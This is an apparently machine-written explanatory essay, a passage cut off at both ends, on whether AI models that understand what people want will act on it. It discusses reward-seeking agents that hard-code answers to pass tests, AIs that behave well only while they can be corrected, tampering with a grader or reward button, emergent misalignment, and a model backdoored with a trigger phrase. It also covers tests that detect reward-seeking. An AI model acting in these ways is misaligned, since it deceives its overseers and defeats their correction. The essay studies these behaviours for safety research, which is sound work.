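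These questions are separate, but people sometimes treat them as one. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of several statements he denied. The statement about orthogonality included the claims that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs "are not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the rest full of jargon, and assumed that all the claims meant roughly the same thing. But moral internalism is a view about what happens when someone makes a moral judgement, so a person can accept it and still believe that AIs are not automatically nice.

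### Moral judgements and motivation

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby motivated to some extent to avoid it. If a man tells you that eating meat is wrong but orders steak every night without discomfort, you will probably doubt that he means it. When an argument changes someone's mind about which party deserves their vote, they usually want to vote for that party without further persuasion.

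Opponents of internalism point to the amoralist, an imaginary person who agrees that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. If such a person is possible, someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it. Internalists answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", and so isn't making a moral judgement. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are rational or psychologically healthy, since someone with severe depression may keep their moral opinions but lose the will to act on them.

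Psychopathic offenders seem to be the nearest real cases. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested many researchers' belief that these offenders don't understand right and wrong. It compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. The three groups' judgements followed the same pattern, and all three found the harm less acceptable when it required physical contact. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

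The study was small and measured only what the participants said about imaginary cases. It can't refute internalism, because the offenders may have been reporting what other people call wrong. But it is good evidence that someone can reproduce ordinary moral judgements without the concern that usually accompanies them.

Sotala gives a more extreme, though anecdotal, example. An acquaintance who claimed to have no emotional empathy believed until a rather late age that people cried as a tactic for getting sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charismatic, so good social performance may require neither concern for other people nor a correct theory of what they feel.

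The dispute over internalism matters less for AI than it first appears. Knowing that an owner wants an honest report isn't a moral judgement, just as an anthropologist can know that a community forbids eating pork without being reluctant to eat it. Training on prediction rewards this kind of knowledge. Even if internalism is true, it doesn't imply that an AI has any motivation to give the honest report unless the AI itself judges that it *ought* to. Internalism is therefore compatible with an AI that could say exactly what people consider right and had no inclination to do it.

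Even if a more intelligent AI discovered what is right and felt bound to do it, it might not do what people want. Sotala quotes a commenter's suggestion that an AI might begin with roughly human views about animals and come to value a cow's life as much as a human's. People's views may be moving slowly in that direction, but most people enjoy meat, which gives them a reason to hold back that an AI wouldn't have. Whether or not the AI was right, farmers and most people who eat meat would not get what they wanted.

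### From "may not care" to "won't care"

The arguments from Hume, Bostrom and Bensinger show that caring about what people want doesn't follow from knowing it. But we can't estimate from them how many knowledgeable systems will care, because that requires knowing how people build the systems. Similarly, knowing how to open locks doesn't make anyone honest or dishonest. Most locksmiths are honest because of how people enter the trade and what happens to those who steal.

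Sotala makes a related distinction between two claims that an earlier MIRI paper had conflated. The "Indifference Thesis" is that an AI can do great harm without being hostile, as people do when they pave over an ants' nest. The "Difficulty Thesis" is that it is very hard to make an AI care about human values in the right way, even for people who try. Stories about dopamine drips illustrate the Indifference Thesis but provide hardly any evidence for the Difficulty Thesis.

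*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the right kind of caring is a narrow target. Suppose an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", a phrase that fits much of its training text. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to end. It might impose the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might also lead it to "edit" the people it preserves. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is therefore not necessarily close to caring about people in the right way.

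The number of possible wrong goals doesn't show how often training will produce one. Meaningless strings of letters vastly outnumber English sentences, yet language models write English sentences reliably because training penalises nonsense directly. Training penalises a wrong goal only when it leads to conduct that a grader can recognise as bad. An AI whose idea of a person includes nematodes may behave well in every task it receives from a shop owner. The number of possible wrong goals is therefore a serious problem mainly where those goals produce the same scores as the right one.

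If Anyone Builds It also concedes that nobody would have to list every human value, because an AI could have the goal of doing whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. It accepts that this may be possible in principle but calls it "a pipe dream" with systems that developers train instead of designing by hand, whereas others see training as the reason for hope.

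### Goals that a network learns

Bensinger's argument assumed that programmers had to write the AI's criteria before it understood people. But developers of language models usually shape a network's goals after it has learned about people, and nobody has to define happiness in code.

In 2015, Sotala cited evidence that a network given the simple task of judging whether English sentences are valid also learns many regularities of the world. If complex human concepts were that easy to learn, the complexity of human values was a weaker reason for pessimism. He therefore retreated to a "Weak Difficulty Thesis", that human values are harder to "learn and internalize" than most other concepts. By 2023, people were arguing about whether GPT-4's grasp of human values had made the problem easier.

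Loosemore contrasted logical designs, in which an explicit statement defines the goal, with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Today's networks are more like his swarm designs, and they do use context when they interpret requests, so he could claim some credit here too. But his only evidence that swarm systems are safe was the existence of about seven billion humans, whom he counted as such systems, and some humans swindle others. A network's understanding of harm also doesn't determine its attitude to harm, because the preference vector in Gemma reversed its scores for harmful requests when the prompt assigned an evil persona.

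With learning, the knowledge and the goals now develop in the same network, so training can connect them. Suppose the coding agent's activations contain one estimate of what the owner wants and another of what the grader will reward. Training strengthens whatever connections lead to high scores. If the agent's choices come to depend on the first estimate, it cares about the owner's wishes in the functional sense, at least in that kind of work. If they come to depend on the second, it is a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the owner wants, the scores don't favour either outcome. Training on cases where the two estimates differ would help, but only if the grader rewards what the owner wants in those cases.

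Sotala discusses two predictions about what will happen if people teach an AI human values. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed that an AI will very likely come to hold these values if people teach it thoroughly and consistently while it grows to human-level intelligence, through practical situations as well as abstract lessons. His prediction also assumes that the AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. The rival prediction is that learned values leave many "degrees of freedom", so an AI might show human-like values in every test but extend them to new situations in ways that most people would reject.

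One reason Sotala takes the rival prediction seriously is that many people may behave well only because others reward and punish them. The saying that power corrupts suggests that such people behave worse once this pressure disappears. An AI might likewise learn that good behaviour benefits it while people can correct it, then stop behaving well once people no longer can.

Making every value permanent wouldn't solve this, because people want some of their values to change. In Sotala's example, the arrival of aeroplanes forced societies to revise their idea of what a landowner owns, and an AI that treated the old property rules as unchangeable would have got in the way. So the AI has to hold some values for their own sake and others only as long as they serve a purpose, and its teachers may not always know which are which.

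How an AI is trained also matters. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's language models are helpful and honest mainly because they learn by imitation. A network that predicts what a considerate person would write also reproduces that person's considerate choices. The essay predicts that future AI will depend on reinforcement learning, which favours whatever actions earn the most reward. Because reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language", it predicts that the old problem of AI taking its goals too literally will return, and that AIs will treat people as a resource to exploit.

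Developers already use a lot of reinforcement learning, and some of the rewards come from human raters or language models, which can recognise an absurdly literal answer but can miss a subtle trick. Many tasks for coding agents instead use a rigid formula, such as the number of tests that pass. The shop owner's three tests are a small example, since they reward any code that satisfies them literally. The essay's prediction is therefore more plausible for skills that agents learn from automatic scores than for manners that they learn from human writing.

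### What an accurate model is worth as evidence

Caring doesn't follow from an accurate model of people, but the model could still be evidence of caring. How strong this evidence is depends on how often systems that don't care have accurate models too. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let *C* mean that a system cares about what people want and *A* that it models people accurately. Then

*P*(*C* | *A*) = *P*(*A* | *C*)*P*(*C*) / [*P*(*A* | *C*)*P*(*C*) + *P*(*A* | not *C*)*P*(not *C*)]

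Suppose we initially think a highly capable system is as likely to care about what people want as not, so *P*(*C*) is 0.5. Such a system would almost certainly model people accurately in either case, say with probability 0.99 if it cares and 0.97 if it doesn't. Finding an accurate model then raises the probability that it cares only to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.485), or 50.5%, so we learn almost nothing about its motives.

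A weaker system might learn about human values only if developers train it on them. Suppose such a system has a 90% chance of modeling those values accurately if it cares about them, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Finding an accurate model would then raise the probability that it cares from 50% to 75%. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| System | Accurate model if it cares | Accurate model if it doesn't | Probability of caring after finding an accurate model | After finding an inaccurate one |
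|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 0.99 | 0.97 | 50.5% | 25% |
| Weaker | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |

The argument from world models to good intentions needs evidence that networks learn about people simply because doing so helps them predict text or achieve goals. But the stronger that evidence is, the more we should expect an indifferent system to have the same knowledge, and the less we can infer from that knowledge about whether a system cares. If prediction alone were enough to produce an accurate model of people in every capable system, finding one would not change our estimate of how likely the system is to care.

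The table does show that a bad model of people would be evidence about whether a system cares what they want. If a highly capable system misunderstood people, that would make it less likely that it cared, because a system that cared would have had an extra reason to learn what they want.

A better argument from knowledge to caring is that a network that already understands what people want may be easier to train to care about it. If so, we should start with a higher probability that a system trained this way will care, for example 60% instead of 20%. But the evidence for the higher figure has to come from experiments on whether such training works. Once the starting estimate includes that evidence, finding an accurate model of what people want in another capable system barely changes it.

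A system's behavior can be much better evidence, provided that caring and indifferent systems would behave differently. Suppose a coding agent finds a failing test and has every reason to think nobody else will discover it. An agent that cares about the owner would report the failure 90% of the time, and one that doesn't care would report it 30% of the time. If the agent initially seemed 50% likely to care, a single honest report raises that estimate to 75%. But if the agent suspects that a researcher is watching, an indifferent agent may report the failure nearly as often as a caring one, so a report should hardly change the estimate.

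## Using a model's knowledge of values as a target for training

Even if knowing what people want doesn't make a network care about it, developers may be able to train the network until its concept of what people want governs its choices. For this to work, the concept must be accurate enough to serve as a target, and training must not lead the network to act on a different concept that earns the same scores.

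### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that GPT-4 had made one part of this, value identification, easier than earlier writers expected. Value identification is the problem of obtaining an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would.

Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates why specifying human values once looked so hard. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a machine that makes whatever you specify come true but doesn't understand English. You set it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding exceptions and still miss one, because you also care about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser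 degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

GPT-4 works without such a list of exceptions. Barnett observed that it usually does what a user means, even when the literal instruction would allow something absurd, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person, at least when they are described in text. Developers could soon ask a similar model about any outcome and use its answers as the missing function.

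Barnett distinguished this from understanding, since a model might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a judge because it lies or stays silent. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about people or had completely solved value identification.

His evidence was everyday use of GPT-4, and today's models are far more capable. But matching an average person is a modest standard. The survey studies found that models largely miss how groups differ, so a function based on a model's answers may rank outcomes well for most people but badly for a minority.

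### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people will approve of. He thinks it is straightforward in principle to get a complicated concept into an AI's predictions, but not into its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes shaping those preferences harder. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need them, but rough bearings aren't why nobody can build one.

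In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the Outcome Pump story, denying that he or MIRI had ever argued that superintelligences would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the story is about how complex those values are, and so about how much people would have to get an AI to want.

Bensinger argued that it should be harder to make an AI want what humans value than to make it understand those values. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics and astrophysics too, so general training tends to correct the fault. But an AI that is indifferent to people may still predict stars and markets well. He added that an AI with half of human values is under no particular pressure to acquire the rest.

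One participant objected that developers decide what training penalises, so if half of the training examples penalise bad conduct, a network is penalised for bad preferences just as it is for false beliefs. Bensinger replied that an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might behave well in training so that it can calculate them later, and the penalties would then never change that goal. His reply exposes a gap in the objection, but it applies only to an AI that already has such a goal and can plan around its training.

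Soares thought Barnett had chosen the wrong test, because the target has to stay good when a very powerful AI pursues it as far as it can. Knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre isn't enough to meet that standard. Soares doubted that people could state such a target directly, but he thought careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever they would conclude after enough reflection. Pointing it at a language model's prediction of what they would conclude would be riskier, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could cause large differences in the result.

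Barnett asked Soares to name some moral reflection that people can do but models would not manage by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that upcoming models, if trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with an indirect scheme of this kind by themselves. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

### Where they disagree

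Much of the argument was about what MIRI had believed years earlier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that their critics have "no standard argument to respond to", and this exchange shows how that can happen. The two sides agree on more of the substance than their tone suggests.

| Claim | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could predict what people value | Yes | Yes |
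| Understanding values is enough to make an AI care about them | No | No |
| A judge of outcomes that people can consult removes a major obstacle | Yes | No, the main obstacle is elsewhere |
| Judgement as good as an ordinary person's is a good enough target | Yes | No, it would fail under a powerful AI |
| Developers can make an AI adopt a chosen target | Uncertain | Nobody knows how |

The third row matters because developers can now use GPT-4 to judge outcomes fairly well while they can still retrain the systems being judged. Bensinger's genie understood people only after it had become too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not foreseen GPT-4. Barnett is right that having this ability early is an advantage, regardless of what anyone believed in 2007.

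The size of the advantage depends on the last row of the table. In a later exchange beneath the story, Yudkowsky granted that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches but said it would not reduce what has to end up inside the AI. Also, no one can connect a function to an AI directly. It has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works too. Barnett replied that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that supervisors could use other AI tools to avoid being deceived.

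Another commenter offered an analogy from genetics. A biologist may have a short program that scores genomes for a desired trait and still be unable to produce a cell with a high-scoring genome, because the program doesn't edit cells. Someone replied that the analogy holds only if developers have no way of using a network's concepts to direct its behaviour. Developers do have some ways of doing this, such as the preference vector that steered Gemma's choices. But steering affects behaviour only while it is applied, and a training target has to govern what the system does without steering.

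### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how ordinary training might produce an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what people value, without anyone knowing exactly how.

Wentworth starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but no part of it is labelled "values", so a programmer could not tell an AI which part to pursue. Likewise, no part of a simulated forest is labelled "tree". Yet image networks often have a simple internal signal for trees, such as a single neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a tree that matters far away from it and drops the rest, such as the exact position of each molecule. Such summaries are useful to a network with limited capacity.

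If human values are a similar summary of people, a network trained on prediction may also represent them simply. Wentworth gave this a probability of about 70%. He later thought that the things people care about were very likely to be natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves. The experiments with value vectors partly fit the hopeful view, but the axis that predicted how models resolve conflicts between values looked cruder than a full set of values.

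Developers next train the network on labels that show, always imperfectly, what people want. Wentworth hopes that the network's existing concept of human values will be the easiest way for it to predict the labels, and that the labels will be too noisy for it to learn the process that produced them, which would predict them more exactly. The labels must still be accurate enough to single out human values, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

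He put the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the network has a simple concept of values. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. These are one person's guesses from 2020. He worried most that developers would keep whichever systems seemed to do what people want, and so select for systems that are good at appearing to do it. Even if this approach worked, nobody could be sure that it had.

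### What the labeller will approve

The competing target is the labeller's approval. The network can predict a label by estimating what is good or by estimating what the labeller will think is good, much as the coding agent could rely on its estimate of what the owner wants or of the score the grader will give.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this choice using the example of a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what a security camera will show. The AI carries out plans whose predicted videos people would like. Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict the video correctly. So the researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is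 the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

They can train the reporter only on cases in which people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and reports that the diamond is gone. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that the diamond is safe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people.

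If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If people make even one mistake, the human simulator copies it and still gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the true answer. The same problem arises with values, where a concept of what people want corresponds to the direct translator and a concept of what the labeller will approve corresponds to the human simulator.

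### A thousand labels

A calculation shows how strongly mistakes favour the approval concept. Suppose people label 1,000 programs as good or bad and get 50 wrong, each time approving a bad program because it came with a confident summary. A common way to compare explanations of data is to add the bits needed to specify each explanation to the bits needed to correct its errors. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.

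The concept of true values disagrees with 5% of the labels. If it treats those disagreements as random noise, the cost of correcting them is

1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits

The approval concept predicts every label, including the mistakes, so it needs no corrections. The concept of true values gives a shorter explanation of the labels only if it takes at least 286 fewer bits to specify than the approval concept.

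That is a lot when the network already contains both concepts. Picking one item out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of a billion takes about 30. So even if true values were among the network's thousand most prominent concepts and approval were only among the top billion, true values would have an advantage of just 20 bits. At the same error rate, about 70 labels would cancel that advantage.

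The table shows how the penalty changes with the number and kind of mistakes. Random mistakes, such as a slip of the mouse, can't be predicted from either concept.

| Labels | Predictable mistakes | Random mistakes | Extra bits for the true-values concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 2,864 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 118 |
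| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Predictable labeling mistakes distort the comparison, but random ones don't, which is why Wentworth could hope that noisy labels would work. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the distortion worse, because the information needed to specify a concept stays fixed while the information needed to correct for the mistakes grows. A more capable network doesn't solve the problem either. As one participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out, a better model of the world makes every concept in it easier to specify, including the wrong ones, and only the difference in how easy they are to specify matters.

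Real training doesn't search for the shortest explanation, so a network might come to rely on true values early because that concept is prominent, and developers might stop training before it learns the labellers' mistakes. It could also end up using a mixture. The 286 bits measure the pressure from the labels. Finding out how networks respond to it requires experiments, and tests that measure reward-seeking directly are a start.

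### Better labels and their limits

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the pressure on the network to simulate people. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the label if the person then becomes unsure. They could also search for the few labels that add most to the pressure, and check those again. For the shop's programs, a critic might only need to suggest changing the rate table and running the program again.

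Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would do equally well in training, and training might favor the human simulator because it is simpler. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a world made of a huge grid of cells. People there see only blurry objects and know a few rules about how the objects move. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, while a human simulator needs only the people's rules. As the patterns get larger, the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator.

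Developers could try to reward some other property that only a direct translator has. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss favouring reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

These are deliberately worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible network that would defeat it, so their counterexamples don't show how often real networks would do so. The grid world is also a poor match for much of what a language model knows. The model learned about honesty and kindness from human writing, so its concepts are probably close to human ones and need little translation. The grid world is a better match for an AI that makes plans no person can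 follow, because nobody has written about what those plans would lead to.

### Learned faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to expect AI to learn values close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. For example, an AI whose goals left out boredom might fill the future by repeating one excellent moment endlessly. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet a network that learns from photographs includes the nose, which a child drawing from memory might forget. She shows eight computer-generated faces, not selected for quality, that all look normal. If AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

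Soares was unimpressed and asked to see the image that a network rates *most* facelike. A face generator produces typical examples, whereas an AI that pursues a goal looks for the option that scores highest. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest, they tend to get strange patterns, because the search finds the classifier's flaws.

Suppose one in every 1,000 programs the shop owner's agent might write is a trick that the grader scores above any honest program. If the agent writes one program and submits it, it submits a trick 0.1% of the time. If it writes 5,000 and submits the one with the highest score, it submits a trick 99.3% of the time, even though the grader is equally accurate in both cases.

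Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to search so hard. Many image generators combine a score with a model of what realistic images look like, which keeps the results normal. Similarly, developers of language models often penalise a model during training if its answers drift too far from those it gave before that training. An agent that stays close to what people usually do will avoid most strange tricks, but it will also miss good solutions that nobody has tried. The comparison with faces is therefore encouraging about assistants that behave like competent people, but much less so about systems that search for plans beyond human ability.

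Grace's second argument doesn't depend on faces. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range rather than a single point. A future controlled by an AI with values in that range would be no worse for you, on average, than one controlled by other people. How wide the range is, and how close to it training would bring an AI's values, are open questions.

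### Moving good and bad together

An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that a network may not have to learn each value separately. If it did, developers would have to find and label examples for all of them. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

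In a comparison, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but training on these examples did not produce the broad change in behaviour, so the code alone can't explain that change. The model that did change seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then to have behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

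This is evidence that good and bad conduct are connected inside the network, perhaps along one general direction that narrow training can move the model along. It counts against Bensinger's claim that having half of human values creates no pressure towards the rest, at least for networks that learned those values from human writing. Miles Wang and other researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model that narrow training had changed in this way.

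But most of the altered model's answers were still acceptable, so the connection is loose. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so anyone testing without it would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment also can't distinguish true values from approval. A labeller who noticed a hidden security hole would disapprove of it, so the training examples are bad by both standards, and training against them would move both concepts. A researcher could separate the two by training a model on the 1,000 labels with the confident summaries, then testing it on new cases in which a bad program comes with a more persuasive summary than a good one.

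### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

Yudkowsky also objected to using a language model's concept of values as an AI's goal. Even if developers could do this, he would not want a prediction of how people talk about morality to determine the future. He would aim for something more limited, such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) or low impact on the world. He thought the training data lacked these concepts because they play no part in ordinary human life.

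Another participant pointed out that people do write about such things, and that much of corrigibility is continuing to do what certain people say. Human writing contains many apprentices, employees and civil servants who take instructions. It has far fewer characters who would willingly let someone else change what they care about, so a network may have the concept but have been trained on few examples of anyone acting on it.

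Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce AIs with alien motives, even if they seem friendly. They argue that an AI powerful enough to act fully on such motives would largely displace people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, answered in 2025 that an AI can have rather alien motives and still be safe. He agreed that it would be dangerous to give such an AI unlimited power to shape the world. But he argued that developers mainly need it to follow instructions and not seize power in the situations it actually meets, which doesn't require a complete copy of human values.

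By this standard, the shop's coding agent has to report the failing test, ask before it does anything drastic and stop when the owner tells it to, but it doesn't have to share the owner's feelings about free Saturdays. This is a much easier target to specify, and labellers can check most of it.

Even when the training target is a model's knowledge of human values, the model could learn to seek approval instead. The rules "tell the owner the truth" and "tell the owner what will pass for the truth" earn the same labels until the owner makes a mistake about what is true. The situations that matter most are rare ones in which an agent could really escape correction and gain from doing so. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI that chance just to see what it does, and if they stage a fake one, the AI may realise it is a test.

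## Testing whether a model acts on what it knows people want

Suppose the shop owner opens the finished shipping calculator and finds three hard-coded prices. The coding agent may have misjudged what the owner wanted, for example by mistaking the live copy for the demonstration copy. It may have known the owner wanted a working calculator but failed to use that knowledge when writing the code. Or it may have known this but pursued something else, such as a high score from the grader.

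The owner sees the same code in each case, but the remedy differs. A clearer request helps if the agent misjudged the task, and a reminder may help if it had the knowledge but didn't use it. If the agent is trying to get a high score, its developers have to change its goal.

A researcher can tell the causes apart by finding out what the agent thinks the owner wants and then changing one thing at a time. The table shows what to expect when only one cause is present.

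| Cause of the bad code | Agent's estimate of what the owner wants | After a reminder of the owner's wish | After a change in what the agent believes the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Wrong | Code improves | Little change |
| Unused knowledge | Right | Code improves | Little change |
| A different aim | Right | Code improves only if the agent expects the grader to check | Code follows the grader |

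Real agents rarely fit these cases so neatly, and the same agent may fail for different reasons at different times. A reminder can also mislead the researcher, because an agent that is trying to get a high score may treat it as a hint about the grading and write good code only to raise its score.

### Walking into known walls

Knowledge that a model has but doesn't act on is easiest to study where nobody can dispute the right action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, play a game on a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every turn it received the full map as text, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 games, with 3,194 moves in total.

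To compare the moves with the model's beliefs and aims, they had to estimate both. They trained probes to read the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. For the aims, they used inverse reinforcement learning to give each state of the game a value that would explain the model's own moves. The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up by not making the best move for its own beliefs and aims:

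gap = max*ₐ* E[*g*(state after move *a*)] − E[*g*(state after the chosen move)]

Here *g* is the estimated value of a state, and E is an average over the possible current states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the model is in cell A and 0.2 that it is in cell B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, or 1.6 on average. Moving up is worth 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, or 0.7 on average. If the model moves up, the gap is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

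The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. In states that were not in the probes' training data, reasoning reduced the gap from 0.316 to 0.199. The moves became more consistent with the model's beliefs even though the probes decoded those beliefs less precisely after reasoning. The probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it.

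The gap is reported to three decimal places, but its size is less certain than that. In new states, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the researchers misjudge the model's aims, they will measure a gap even when the model acts perfectly on its beliefs. Part of the fall in the gap with reasoning may therefore come from a better estimate of the aims.

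In a related game with four rooms, the researchers used the same activations but fitted values to a perfect planner's moves instead of the model's. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations evidently held enough information to work out nearly every correct move, although the fitting procedure may have done part of that computation itself.

The most vivid evidence comes from only three moves. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers showed it the same map and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may have worked this out only because they asked.

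Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model partway through its reasoning, made it name a move and asked it six questions about its current situation. The model's preferred move changed 682 times between consecutive interruptions, but at least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. Many of its bad decisions therefore had a cause other than a mistake about what the questions covered.

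Written reasoning strongly influenced the moves. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it had given that move at least 95%. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. An agent may thus need its user's wish in its context when it decides, which fits the earlier result that GPT 5.5 did better on changing database requests when researchers restated the current one at every step. But the researchers chose the added sentence without regard to whether it was true, so a misleading note in a project file might redirect an agent just as easily.

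### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The grid model gained nothing by walking into walls, but an agent that hard-codes prices may be doing so to get a high score. Asking the agent won't reliably reveal its motive, because an agent that wants approval has a reason to give the answer people approve of.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead change what a model believes about its grader and watch whether its behaviour follows. They avoid putting the belief in the prompt, since a model might not believe it or might recognise a test. GPT-5.5, faced with a conflict between a grader and its users, treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers therefore instil the belief through training:

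1. They describe two invented worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
2. A language model expands each description into thousands of documents, such as memos, blog posts and news articles. These cover only what the grader and the users like. They never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't pick up the behaviour by imitation.
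3. The researchers train one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 80% of programs, and the copy that believes the grader dislikes them uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows its users, and near zero for one that ignores both the grader and the users.

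The documents have to describe two parties because a helpful model might otherwise reason that whatever the grader rewards is probably what users want. Early trials described one party at a time and ran into a version of this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions.

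To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it mostly did so for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training did move it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but the validation is weakest for agents that serve their users, which are the ones the shop owner most needs the test to recognise.

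### Breaking a promise for the grader

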